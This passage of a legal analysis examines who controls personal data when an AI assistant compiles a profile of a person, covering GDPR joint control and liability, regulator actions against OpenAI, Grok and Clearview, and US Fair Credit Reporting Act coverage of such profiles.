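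Clearview has appealed again. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case from 19 to 21 October 2026, and judgment appears to be pending. According to the campaign group Privacy International, Clearview denies both that it monitors anyone itself and that its processing relates to its customers' monitoring. It also argues that services to foreign states are exempt. A people-search company with private customers couldn't use the foreign-state argument, but it would benefit if Clearview won on both of the other points.

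## The case for joint control, and how liability would be divided

A tribunal treated Clearview and its customers as joint controllers because each did part of the work in a search. The work is divided similarly when an AI assistant writes a profile. The user supplies the name and the reason for asking, and the assistant's provider supplies the tools, filters and storage.

The Board considers that two parties can share control without ever discussing it, as long as their decisions complement each other and the processing would be impossible without both of them. A search for the neighbour fits this description because it needs both the user's request and the provider's service. The Board adds that someone who uses another company's tool for their own purposes will probably share in deciding the means of the processing.

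The main alternative to joint control is that the user and the provider are separate controllers. In one of the Board's examples, a travel agency sends its customers' details to an airline and a hotel. All three are separate controllers because each does its own job with its own systems. If they set up a shared booking platform and agree which data to store and who can see them, they become joint controllers for the platform. A user and an assistant provider never reach such an agreement. But they take part in the same search, whereas the airline and the hotel each make their own booking.

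Joint control also requires each party to have a purpose of its own beyond being paid. The argument for joint control therefore depends on the same question as the argument against the provider alone, which is whether running a service that researches people is such a purpose, as running a search engine was for Google.

### Alice, Bob and the smart speaker

Some months before ChatGPT appeared, van Mil and Quintais applied the Court's judgments to Google Assistant in *A Matter of (Joint) control?* (2022). They imagined three spoken requests to a smart speaker in the home of a woman called Alice.

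Alice first asks what the GDPR is. For this question, Google is the controller, and Alice is the person whose data it processes. Van Mil and Quintais reject the argument that she is also a controller because she chose the tool and wanted the answer. They object that this would impose duties on the person the law protects.

When Alice then asks for a song on Spotify, Spotify becomes a joint controller with Google for collecting her request and passing it on, because Spotify deliberately built the connection to the assistant, took it through Google's review and stood to profit from it. Under *Fashion ID*, each company is the sole controller for what it does with the data afterwards.

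Finally, Alice's roommate Bob asks for a different song. Van Mil and Quintais conclude that Alice is a joint controller with Google and Spotify for collecting and transmitting Bob's data, because she chose the assistant, left it on standby, and could have unplugged it or changed the song herself. They think the household exemption arguably covers her, but probably wouldn't if the assistant on her phone picked up bystanders' voices while she was running errands.

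If Alice is a joint controller, someone who asks a chatbot about a neighbour probably is too. Alice only left a device switched on, and Bob chose to speak to it, whereas the chatbot's user picks the neighbour and asks for information without the neighbour's knowledge. By the same reasoning as in the Spotify example, a people-search company that builds a connector for an AI assistant might share control over the transmission of the neighbour's name, as well as being the controller of its own files.

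Van Mil and Quintais consider this result undesirable. Alice can tell Bob little except that his words go to Google for further processing, and she probably can't give him a copy of all his data. They quote the Advocate General in *Fashion ID*, who warned that making everyone responsible "means that no-one will in fact be responsible". They also cite the legal scholar Michèle Finck, who argues that companies can use the presence of many controllers to complicate enforcement while keeping the real power.

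Finck would reserve the role for parties whose influence on purposes and means goes "beyond the mere choice of a platform or service" and who have real control over the data and software. Van Mil and Quintais endorse this test for private uses and leave commercial uses to further research. The test would probably make the assistant provider the only controller in the private case. In the company case, it could let a recruitment firm avoid responsibility for a search it ordered, because the firm can't change the software. The Court has since kept to its broad reading in *Russmedia*.

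### The UK consultation

In August 2024, the UK regulator, the ICO, opened a consultation called the *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*. It was more worried about businesses that accept sole responsibility for a model they can't inspect than about consumers. The ICO says a controller makes the "overarching decisions" about processing, which include the type of data (such as video), the categories (such as names or social media posts), and the sources (such as Wikipedia or a particular social network).

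Many businesses use "closed-access" models, which they can reach only through the developer's service. The developer's earlier decisions about training data, design and safeguards partly determine how the model will handle data, and the business may not know enough to understand or change them. The ICO advised such businesses either to obtain the information they need or to recognise that the developer controls part of the processing. It thought that many companies described themselves as controller and processor when "joint controllers" would be more accurate.

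One of the ICO's examples fits the recruitment firm well. A consultancy analyses the queries that people type into another company's search product. The consultancy is a processor if the company has meaningful influence over how and why it analyses them. It could be a joint controller if the company's instructions are "high-level" and the consultancy uses a lot of its own judgement. The recruitment firm's instruction to find out everything about an applicant is very high-level.

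The ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* reports that the regulator received only 16 responses, and that five of the seven respondents who used its survey agreed with its analysis. Developers accepted that they control the training of their models but not what customers do with them. They argued that they are usually processors when customers use the models, or that customers have entirely separate purposes. A trade body warned that the stronger party could push its duties onto the weaker one, and that joint control might delay answers to people who ask for their data. One technology company preferred clear contracts.

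The ICO kept its position in a report that A&O Shearman's *ICO publish outcome report on AI consultation series* dates to 12 December 2024. It answered that contracts don't override the facts and that joint control doesn't mean equal responsibility. It considers joint control more likely where the parties share "objectives or influence", but influence alone doesn't meet the legal definition. The consultation dealt mainly with training and adapting models, though the ICO mentioned web retrieval and AI agents as parts of the supply chain.

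On 8 October 2026, the ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents that covers who the controller is (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026). The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) explains that courts will have to take the code into account, but doesn't expect the code to take effect until 2027. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on AI in advertising, tells organisations to obtain evidence from suppliers about data sources, purposes and responsibilities rather than rely on labels or contractual assurances alone.

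### The arrangement between joint controllers

Under Article 26 of the GDPR, joint controllers must agree openly on who performs which duties, in particular who informs the profiled person and who answers that person's requests. The agreement must reflect their real roles, and its essence must be available to the profiled person. Whatever they agree, that person can exercise their rights against each of them. An applicant could therefore ask the recruitment firm for a copy of the profile even if the firm and the provider have agreed that the provider will handle all such requests.

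*Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020* (McAuley, Edwards and colleagues, 2020), a response to the Board's draft, recommended that the arrangement take into account which controller is best placed to perform each duty. The final guidelines include this among the factors to consider. The recruitment firm knows how to reach the applicant and can correct its own files, but only the provider can delete its logs or change how the assistant tells namesakes apart. Some duties can't be divided. For example, each controller needs a lawful ground for what it does.

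A standard user agreement could serve as the arrangement, since Article 26 prescribes no form. The Board recommends a binding document, and terms of service are normally binding. But most terms cover the provider's relationship with its customer, and the neighbour has never seen them. The provider would at least have to publish a summary that people who appear in its answers can find and understand. A clause that made the user responsible for everything would not reflect the parties' real roles. A business contract that describes the provider as a processor does not divide a controller's duties between the parties.

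If the two parties have no valid arrangement, they breach Article 26 but remain joint controllers, because their role depends on the facts. The Board doesn't accept unequal bargaining power as an excuse. One argument for this strictness is that pressure on customers would encourage the platform to comply, as the Advocate General expected in *Wirtschaftsakademie*. That would work better with large customers than with small ones.

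In the private case, the household exemption may cover one joint controller and not the other. None of the Court's judgments on joint control involved such a pair. The provider can't claim the user's exemption, so it would owe the neighbour all of a controller's duties for the operations it shares with the user. The neighbour could ask the provider to delete its copy. They couldn't use the GDPR to make the user delete the user's copy, though national privacy law might help.

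### Who pays for the damage

Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation when an infringement causes them damage, including non-material damage such as distress. Any controller involved in the processing is liable. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. An applicant's claim against the provider for a false statement in a profile can therefore depend on whether the provider is a controller or a processor.

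A company escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage, so even a small share of responsibility keeps it liable. A recruitment firm might escape liability if hackers stole the provider's copy of a profile and the firm had no part in the security failure. It could hardly do so if it had rejected an applicant because of a false profile.

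If several parties are responsible for the same damage, each is liable for all of it, so the applicant can claim the full sum from whichever is easiest to sue. Whoever pays in full can then recover the others' shares. Recital 146 allows a court that has all the parties before it to divide the sum immediately, provided the applicant receives full compensation. These rules can also apply to a controller and a processor, so an applicant doesn't always have to prove joint control to benefit from them.

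Suppose the assistant attaches a namesake's fraud conviction to an applicant's profile, and the recruitment firm rejects her without checking. She proves that she would otherwise have got the job. A court finds that both companies infringed the GDPR and awards her €9,000 for lost wages and €3,000 for distress. It holds the firm one-third responsible because it didn't check, and the provider two-thirds responsible because its assistant merged the two people's records. The sums and shares are invented, and the GDPR has no formula for calculating them.

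| Situation | Who pays the applicant | Firm's final cost | Provider's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint controllers; she sues only the firm | The firm pays €12,000 and recovers €8,000 from the provider | €4,000 | €8,000 |
| Joint controllers; she sues both and the court divides the sum | The firm pays €4,000 and the provider €8,000 | €4,000 | €8,000 |
| Joint controllers; she sues only the firm and the provider is insolvent | The firm pays €12,000 and recovers nothing | €12,000 | €0 |
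| The provider is a processor that met its duties and followed instructions | The firm pays €12,000 | €12,000 | €0 |

The last row covers a case in which the court blames only the firm. It shows why a provider would rather be a processor and why its customers might not want that.

The contract might also cap the provider's liability at a year's subscription, say €600. The applicant isn't a party to that contract, so she would still receive €12,000. But if the cap were valid between the two companies, the firm would recover €600 instead of €8,000 and bear €11,400 itself. Article 82 doesn't address such caps, so their effect would depend on the contract and national law.

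In the private case, a provider that compensated the neighbour could not use Article 82 to recover part of the money from an exempt user, because the user would not have broken the GDPR.

### Three questions that divide the four views

The controller could be the assistant provider, the user, a component supplier, or several of these jointly. This depends on who set the purpose, who chose the sources and kinds of data, and who keeps or reuses the result.

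Who set the purpose depends largely on whether a court looks at the single search, which the recruitment firm ordered, or at the whole service, which the provider runs. Supporters of joint control can accept both descriptions, as long as the two purposes are closely linked. A people-search company had its own purpose before the firm or the provider became involved.

Who chooses the sources and kinds of data can differ between two customers of the same product. A recruiter who limits the agent to professional websites and past jobs decides much of this, but if the recruiter asks for everything, the agent and the tools the provider has connected determine it. The supplier of an address database chose the records in it but not the other pages the agent opened. A regulator could investigate who made these choices by comparing the user's request with the provider's standing instructions and the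 log of pages visited.

Whoever keeps a copy for their own use is a controller for that copy. The ICO rejected some respondents' argument that, because customers also benefit, a developer could still be a processor when it used their data to improve its models. Reuse doesn't automatically make the provider a controller for the original search, but after *Russmedia* a broad right to reuse material can count as evidence that the provider has its own purpose. A provider that wants to be a processor could give up that right in its contract. Giving up the choice of sources would be harder, because the provider would have to change how the agent works.

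## What regulators have found in cases against chatbot companies

Regulators have brought few cases against chatbot companies, and most concern how a company trained its model. Training a model and answering a question are separate operations under *Fashion ID*. A finding that OpenAI was responsible for ChatGPT's training data therefore doesn't settle who is responsible when a user asks ChatGPT about a neighbour.

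| Action | Company addressed | Subject | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's decision 755 | OpenAI | Training, privacy notices, age checks and a data breach | Annulled because the wrong authority decided it |
| Canada's joint findings | OpenAI | Training, and answers about people | Resolved on conditions federally; partly unresolved in three provinces |
| Complaints by the privacy group noyb | OpenAI | False answers about named people | No known decision |
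| Irish inquiry into Grok | X's Irish company | Sexualised images | Open |
| UK investigation into Grok | X and xAI | Sexualised images | Open |
| US Federal Trade Commission subpoenas | OpenAI and Anthropic | Possible breaches of consumer protection law | Open |

### Italy's fine and the Court of Rome

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the Italian data protection authority (the Garante) temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April and told OpenAI to make several changes and run a public information campaign.

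The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024. In its decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, it described ChatGPT as a service that OpenAI's American operating company, OpenAI OpCo, offered and managed. It fined the company €15 million and ordered a six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Garante alleged that OpenAI had not shown that it had a lawful ground for training its models before it began, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that it had no system for checking users' ages. The Garante also alleged that OpenAI had failed to report the data breach to it and to run the campaign ordered in 2023. None of the alleged infringements concerned a false or intrusive answer about a named person.

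OpenAI appealed on ten grounds, and the court decided only the first, which was whether the Garante had the power to make the decision. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with one lead authority when its processing affects people in several member states. This is the authority in the country of the company's main or only EU establishment, and it must cooperate with the others. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so every national authority could act against it. On 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened its proceedings, the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's establishment.

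The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before that date, and it had sent Ireland its files on those that were continuing. The court rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board. Under that opinion, a case moves to the new lead authority if the company acquires a main or only EU establishment before the first authority has taken its final decision. The Garante took its final decision almost nine months after the company acquired its Irish establishment.

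The Board had written that the problem arose "mainly" with continuing infringements. The Garante took this to exclude completed ones, but the judge took "mainly" to mean that they were included. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, gives a further reason. If jurisdiction depended on the type of infringement, an authority would have to examine the substance of a case before it knew whether it had jurisdiction. The court also found that none of the exceptions, such as the one for urgent measures, applied.

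On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision, including the campaign. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the full reasons became available on 28 May, and the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The judgment refers to OpenAI as the controller in passing, and none of the ten grounds it lists disputes that role. But OpenAI was contesting findings about its training and its duties to users, so it had no reason to argue about who is the controller when an answer concerns someone else.

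ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged infringements. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) pointed out the day after the ruling that the Garante could also appeal. By then, no other European authority had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch, although several had opened investigations in 2023.

The ruling doesn't protect companies that have no EU establishment. In July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the chatbot Character.AI, €158,000. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, the Garante found fault with the company's privacy notice, its protection of minors and its delay in appointing an EU representative. The GDPR requires a representative only from companies not established in the EU, which is presumably why Italy could act alone. These findings, too, concerned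 the service's own users.

### Training data in Canada and Ireland

Canada's federal privacy commissioner and its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta investigated OpenAI together for three years and published their conclusions on 6 May 2026 in *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. Canadian privacy law regulates organisations that collect, use or disclose personal information in the course of business. It makes them accountable for the information under their control, but it has no legal category called "controller".

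The four authorities examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when their investigation began. They found that OpenAI had collected far more personal information from public websites, including social media and discussion forums, than it needed for training, and had not obtained valid consent. OpenAI said this collection was incidental to gathering a large body of text. The authorities disagreed, though they accepted that OpenAI had not set out to collect only personal information.

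OpenAI also argued that its training was not intrusive because the datasets had no index of names and the company didn't use them to learn about particular private individuals or build profiles of them. That argument is somewhat persuasive for training, but it doesn't help a provider whose assistant looks up a user's neighbour, because the assistant searches for one person by name and arranges what it finds into a profile.

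A complaint in Ireland shows how the lack of an index affects someone who asks for their data. In June 2023 a person asked OpenAI for a copy of any of their personal data it had used for training, and for the names of the third parties that had supplied or received their data. The person later complained to the Dutch data protection authority, which passed the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The DPC's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes OpenAI Ireland's response. The company first supplied a copy of the data it held and some information about its training. The complainant was still dissatisfied and objected to the use of their data for training, including information available through search engines. OpenAI Ireland replied that it had not found the person's email address in the training data, but that such a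 search could not find every mention of someone. It also promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training.

The DPC later asked the complainant whether this outcome was acceptable, received no reply, and treated the complaint as withdrawn. OpenAI Ireland had answered as the responsible company, but the DPC did not decide whether the company had complied with the law or who controls ChatGPT's answers.

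The DPC took a tougher approach to the training of Grok. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on European users' public posts. Cross-Border Data Forum reports that the proceedings ended a month later, when X agreed to suspend the processing permanently. In April 2025 the DPC opened a separate inquiry into Grok's training on public posts. X decided to use posts from its own platform to develop a product, without any user asking it to, so these cases don't raise the question of how to divide responsibility between the company and the person who types a request.

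### Canada's findings on answers about people

The Canadian authorities also examined the personal information in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI argued that the privacy laws did not apply to answers that users generate for personal or domestic purposes. If this argument had succeeded, the exemption for private users would have protected the company too.

The Canadian authorities rejected the argument that an exemption for personal use covered OpenAI. Some of the Canadian statutes contain such an exemption, but it covers individuals whose purpose is exclusively personal or domestic, and OpenAI is an organisation running a commercial service. Recital 18 of the GDPR likewise prevents a provider from relying on its customer's household exemption, but leaves open whether the provider is a controller or a processor. The Canadian authorities went further and treated OpenAI as the organisation that discloses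 the information in an answer. OpenAI had acknowledged that it collects, uses and discloses personal information, so the authorities did not have to decide whether the user or some other company was the one disclosing it.

The authorities concluded that OpenAI should have obtained express consent from people who are not public figures, because they would not reasonably expect ChatGPT to disclose information about them. OpenAI told the authorities that it had trained its models to withhold private or sensitive details such as home addresses, even if the details were public. In its own tests, GPT-3.5 withheld them 98% of the time and GPT-4 always did, but OpenAI supplied nothing to corroborate this. It also had no measure of how often the models would repeat rumours or opinions about people, which are personal information too. Quebec's authority found a breach under its own rules, because OpenAI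 could not show that it had documented how people were informed or gave consent.

OpenAI argued more convincingly that private individuals seldom appear in ChatGPT's answers because they are rare in the training data, and that an ordinary web search would usually reveal more about them. That may be true when a model relies only on its training. But an agent that searches the web can find all three pages that name someone's neighbour, even if the model learned nothing usable from them in training.

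In the authorities' own tests, GPT-4 with browsing disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5 without it when asked the same questions. The comparison changed the model as well as adding search, so it doesn't isolate the effect of searching. OpenAI did not explain how the model selected its sources. The authorities still welcomed the browsing feature, provided that OpenAI protects privacy when using it, because the links let users check what they read.

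### Accuracy, correction and the limits of Canada's findings

OpenAI also relied on its users to verify ChatGPT's output. A warning that ChatGPT could make mistakes appeared in small grey type at the bottom of the page. GPT-3.5 gave no sources, so users had no practical way to check a claim about a person. In one test, ChatGPT wrongly named an academic as a participant in a research project and repeated the claim when the investigators questioned it.

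OpenAI had never tested how accurate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about people. It later published such tests for some other models, which answered questions about people correctly 41% of the time on average without web access. On a test that asks for biographies, the newer GPT-5-Thinking had an error rate of 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it. OpenAI described the subjects as notable figures, and there is much more information available about them than about most people.

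Canada's federal law requires information to be as accurate as its purpose demands. The Canadian authorities contrasted writing a wedding speech with assessing a job application, where an invented fact could do serious harm. OpenAI allowed customers to use ChatGPT to support employment decisions as long as a human reviewed them, so it could not assume that every user would tolerate errors. The federal and Alberta authorities found that OpenAI had broken their accuracy rules. British Columbia's authority found a breach only where someone used an answer to make a decision about the person it described or the answer went to another organisation. Quebec's authority made no finding on accuracy, because its rule applies when somebody uses the information to make a decision, and it had no evidence that ChatGPT itself had done so.

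OpenAI claimed an exemption for journalistic material before the Quebec authority, arguing in part that ChatGPT's answers were themselves journalism. The authority rejected this and observed that the answers are partly random in a way OpenAI can't really control. It still held OpenAI responsible for communicating personal information to users. A provider would therefore have difficulty avoiding responsibility in Quebec by arguing that its agent chose the facts unpredictably.

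When someone asks OpenAI to correct a false answer, the company first has to confirm that the information is about that person. If it can't retrain the model to give the right answer, it can put the person's name on a blocklist, which stops ChatGPT from answering questions about them. People with common names may be unable to prove that the information is about them rather than a namesake, in which case OpenAI neither retrains the model nor blocks the name. The authorities found these arrangements inadequate for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

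OpenAI can now also respond to a correction request by prompting ChatGPT to search the web whenever a user asks about the person concerned. The federal commissioner accepted this as part of an adequate correction procedure. Searching may well remove an invented crime from the answer, but ChatGPT then compiles its account from whatever the search returns. If those pages mix up two people or repeat an old accusation, the answer may do the same.

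The authorities did not fine OpenAI. The company disagreed with their findings but promised several changes, and it had already retired the two models. The federal commissioner considered the complaint well-founded but resolved, as long as OpenAI keeps its promises. The British Columbia and Alberta authorities consider the lack of consent unresolved because their statutes set stricter conditions for consent that people have not expressly given. Quebec's authority considers both consent and data retention unresolved and may take further action.

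OpenAI promised to test, by early November 2026, a safeguard that makes its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' underage relatives, even if a current web page contains them. The findings include no such promise for the children of people who aren't public figures, such as the two girls in Utah whom Meta's AI named.

The authorities did not examine what individual users or business customers do with ChatGPT. Their findings make it hard for OpenAI to shift all responsibility to a user, but a recruitment firm that asked ChatGPT for a profile of someone could still be responsible for collecting and using it.

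### Complaints about false statements in Europe

European complaints have raised the same problems with ChatGPT's answers, but no ruling on them is known so far. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed one in April 2024 for a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also suppressing other information about the person.

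noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, its page on the case, names OpenAI's American operating company as the controller. In September 2024 the Austrian authority decided that the case did not fall within its jurisdiction alone, and by January 2025 it was with a complaint-handling unit of the DPC. noyb still listed it as pending in late 2025. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik had earlier complained to the Polish authority about invented details of his own life, and that complaint does not appear to have produced a decision either.

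Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crimes were invented, but ChatGPT correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's accuracy principle. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false statement, improve the model and pay a fine.

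By then ChatGPT could search the web for information about people, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb objected that the false data might remain in the model. It also argued that a general warning about mistakes did not excuse OpenAI, and the Canadian authorities later reached a similar conclusion. No regulator appears to have decided the complaint.

noyb directed the Norwegian complaint, too, at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Irish subsidiary was not solely responsible for decisions about the product. Which company in a group is the controller can therefore affect which authority hears a case. The Court of Rome's reasoning favours Ireland, since it treated OpenAI Ireland as the group's only EU establishment.

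Even a ruling for Holmen might not settle whether a user can be a controller. Holmen asked about himself, and nobody would treat him as a controller who owed duties to himself. The problem arises when a user asks an assistant about someone else, such as a neighbour. The neighbour may find it hard to complain, because the assistant doesn't notify people when a user looks them up.

### Grok's images and home addresses

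In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into sexualised images that people had apparently created with Grok and published on X without the consent of those depicted, including children. It addressed the inquiry to X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company responsible for the platform in the EU (Data Protection Commission, 2026). DW reports that the EU is also investigating Grok and X under the Digital Services Act.

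*Ireland Steps Into Expanding European Probe of Grok & AI-Generated Harm* (GRC Report, 2026) lists the parts of the GDPR under review, including Article 25, on designing a product to protect data, and Article 35, on assessing the risks of processing beforehand. Both articles place their duties on the controller. To find that X's Irish company broke either one, the DPC would have to treat it as a controller of at least some of the processing, even though users requested the images.

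A DPC decision that the company is the controller for Grok's images would be useful authority for AI-written profiles, since in both cases a user names a person or supplies their picture and the company's software produces something new about them. But Grok published the images on a social network, so the DPC could rely on the company's control over publication, as the Court of Justice did in *Russmedia*. A decision on that basis would give little guidance on a profile in a private chat.

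The UK's ICO opened its own investigation in the same month. It covers both X and xAI, according to European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes*. The ICO could therefore divide responsibility between the company that runs the platform and the one that develops the chatbot. Neither the ICO nor the DPC appears to have announced a result.

No regulator appears to have opened a case over the home addresses that Grok gave in Futurism's test. The images affected more people and involved possible criminal offences, which may explain why regulators gave them priority. The DPC has announced an inquiry only into images, but if it widened that inquiry, it could consider addresses under the same GDPR articles.

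### The Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a chatbot company without deciding who the controller is. The agency confirmed in October that it was investigating possible breaches of consumer protection law, CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026). The FTC has not accused Anthropic or OpenAI of breaking the law over a profile.

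The FTC relies on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If a provider advertised that its assistant would not reveal private people's addresses, but it regularly did, the FTC could challenge the promise as deceptive. The FTC would not have to establish whether the provider or the user determined the purpose of each search.

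A practice can also be unfair even if the company made no promise. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The neighbour in the private case can hardly avoid a search they know nothing about. Substantial injury would be easier to prove if an assistant gave a stalker someone's address than if it listed a neighbour's old jobs. The provider would point to the benefits of search, such as finding a lost relative or checking a tradesman's reputation.

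A company can be liable for supplying information about a third person at a customer's request. In 2009 a federal appeals court upheld an FTC case against Accusearch, whose website sold people's confidential telephone records to anyone who ordered them. Outside researchers obtained the records for Accusearch, and the people harmed were those whose calls were listed. It is less clearly wrongful for an assistant to compile a profile from public web pages, because telephone records were confidential by law.

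In an earlier demand, the FTC asked OpenAI about complaints that its products had made false, misleading or disparaging statements about individuals, according to a copy published by the *Washington Post* in July 2023. The harm was much the same as in Holmen's complaint, but the FTC would have to prove an unfair or deceptive practice, not just an inaccurate answer.

Section 5 of the FTC Act can apply to a recruitment firm, an assistant provider and a people-search company, each for its own conduct. It is unlikely to apply to a curious neighbour or a hobbyist who isn't in business. It gives the profiled person no right to get a copy of the profile, have it corrected or sue. Only the FTC can enforce it, and the agency chooses which cases to bring. For some profiles, the agency can use more specific legislation on consumer reports, as it did against the people-search company Spokeo.

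### Profiles compiled by live search

No authority is known to have decided who controls a profile that a chatbot compiles on request by searching the web. The Canadian findings come closest, because they hold the provider responsible for disclosing information about other people even when its user has a purely domestic purpose. But they mainly concern answers a model produced from its training, and they were made under laws that do not use the GDPR's definition of a controller. A UK tribunal treated Clearview AI and its customers as joint controllers, but that case concerned searches of a database Clearview had already built.

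A European authority could decide who the controller is if a neighbour or job applicant obtained a profile of themselves that someone else had requested, and complained about both the provider and the user. A complaint about ChatGPT would probably go to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) unless it affected people in only one country. The DPC might again close the case by amicable resolution without deciding who the controller was.

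## When a compiled profile is a consumer report in the United States

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 US federal statute, places its main duties on businesses that assemble information about people so that others can decide whether to lend to, insure or hire them. It has no equivalent of a data controller. Whether the FCRA covers a profile depends on what the business assembles and what the profile is for. For example, it can cover a profile ordered by a recruiter but not the same text ordered by a neighbour.

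Outten & Golden's *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, the complaint in a 2026 lawsuit over AI hiring software, recounts the concerns of Senator William Proxmire, who sponsored the Fair Credit Reporting Act. He described a company that kept files on 45 million people, covering their drinking, marital troubles and adultery, and collected most of this information by talking to their neighbours. An AI agent gets its information from web pages instead, but an employer can use the resulting profile in the same way.

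### The definitions in the two cases

OpenJurist's *Title 15* defines a consumer report as any communication by a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. Someone must also use the information, expect to use it or have collected it, at least in part, to help decide whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or something else the Act covers, such as renting a home.

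A consumer reporting agency is a business that, for a fee or as a nonprofit cooperative, regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers to provide consumer reports to third parties. The definitions of "consumer reporting agency" and "consumer report" depend on each other. *What Is a Consumer Reporting Agency?*, a guide from Consumer Attorneys, a law firm that represents consumers, describes this as an advantage because a company can't escape the Act just by declaring that it isn't an agency.

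| Part of the definitions | Company case | Private case |
|---|---|---|
| Information about character, reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living | Nearly always present | Nearly always present |
| Use in deciding eligibility | Yes, for a job | No, if the user is only curious |
| A fee | The firm's subscription | Doubtful if the chatbot is free |
| Regularly assembling or evaluating | Either the provider or the firm does this, and courts haven't settled which | Same uncertainty |
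| A purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties | Likely if the provider sells the product for hiring; doubtful for a general-purpose assistant | Unlikely |

The intended use separates the two cases most clearly. A recruiter who asks whether an applicant is reliable is making a hiring decision, while someone curious about a neighbour isn't making any decision the Act covers. But the FCRA has no household exemption, so a parent's search for information about a prospective nanny can count as employment screening in the United States, whereas European law might treat it as a household activity.

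The FCRA doesn't apply when a recruiter reads an applicant's public pages without outside help, because nobody has furnished a report to a third party. But a recruitment firm that regularly compiles profiles of applicants and passes them to employers could itself be a consumer reporting agency, whatever the status of the AI company. The Act exempts some communications from employment agencies to employers, but only with the applicant's consent. That exemption is written for reports based on personal interviews, so it doesn't clearly cover a profile compiled from web pages.

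### People-search companies and their disclaimers

The FTC has used the FCRA against companies that compile profiles much as an AI agent does. Spokeo combined records from hundreds of online and offline sources, including social networks, into profiles that could show a person's address, hobbies, ethnicity and religion. According to the FTC, it marketed them to recruiters and human resources departments from 2008 to 2010. Spokeo then changed its terms to state that it was not a consumer reporting agency and to forbid customers from using its profiles for purposes covered by the FCRA. The FTC alleged that Spokeo did nothing to make existing customers comply. In June 2012, Spokeo agreed to pay $800,000.

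TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate, two affiliated people-search companies, agreed to pay $5.8 million in September 2023. They too had told customers not to use their reports to screen employees or tenants, but the FTC alleged that they marketed the reports for those uses anyway and had no reasonable procedures to make them accurate. It also alleged that the companies told customers that people might have criminal records when those people had only received traffic tickets, and that buttons for removing or flagging wrong information didn't work as promised.

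All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC had interpreted the definitions correctly. In 2012 the FTC had also written to the makers of background-check apps to say that the Act would apply if they had reason to believe customers used their reports for hiring, even if they had a disclaimer.

A disclaimer can help a company that enforces it. Thomson Reuters sells CLEAR, a database that investigators use to look people up. The company prohibited subscribers from using CLEAR for credit or employment checks and had measures to prevent such use. One customer used it to screen a job applicant anyway, and the applicant sued. In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York held that the company was not a consumer reporting agency because it did not intend its information to serve as consumer reports. That test is easier for companies than the FTC's,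 because a company can have reason to believe that some customers screen applicants but not intend to help them.

A general-purpose assistant provider resembles Thomson Reuters if its terms ban employment checks and its software refuses obvious ones, but it resembles Spokeo if its sales staff show recruiters how to research candidates despite the same ban. OpenAI gave customers permission to use ChatGPT in employment decisions, which makes it harder to claim that such uses are unexpected, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI intends to furnish consumer reports.

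### Zabriskie and the software-supplier defence

A provider's other main defence is that it only supplies software and the customer assembles the profile. The leading case is *Zabriskie v. Fed. Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n* (2019), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. That court's rulings bind the federal trial courts in those states, where many AI companies have their headquarters.

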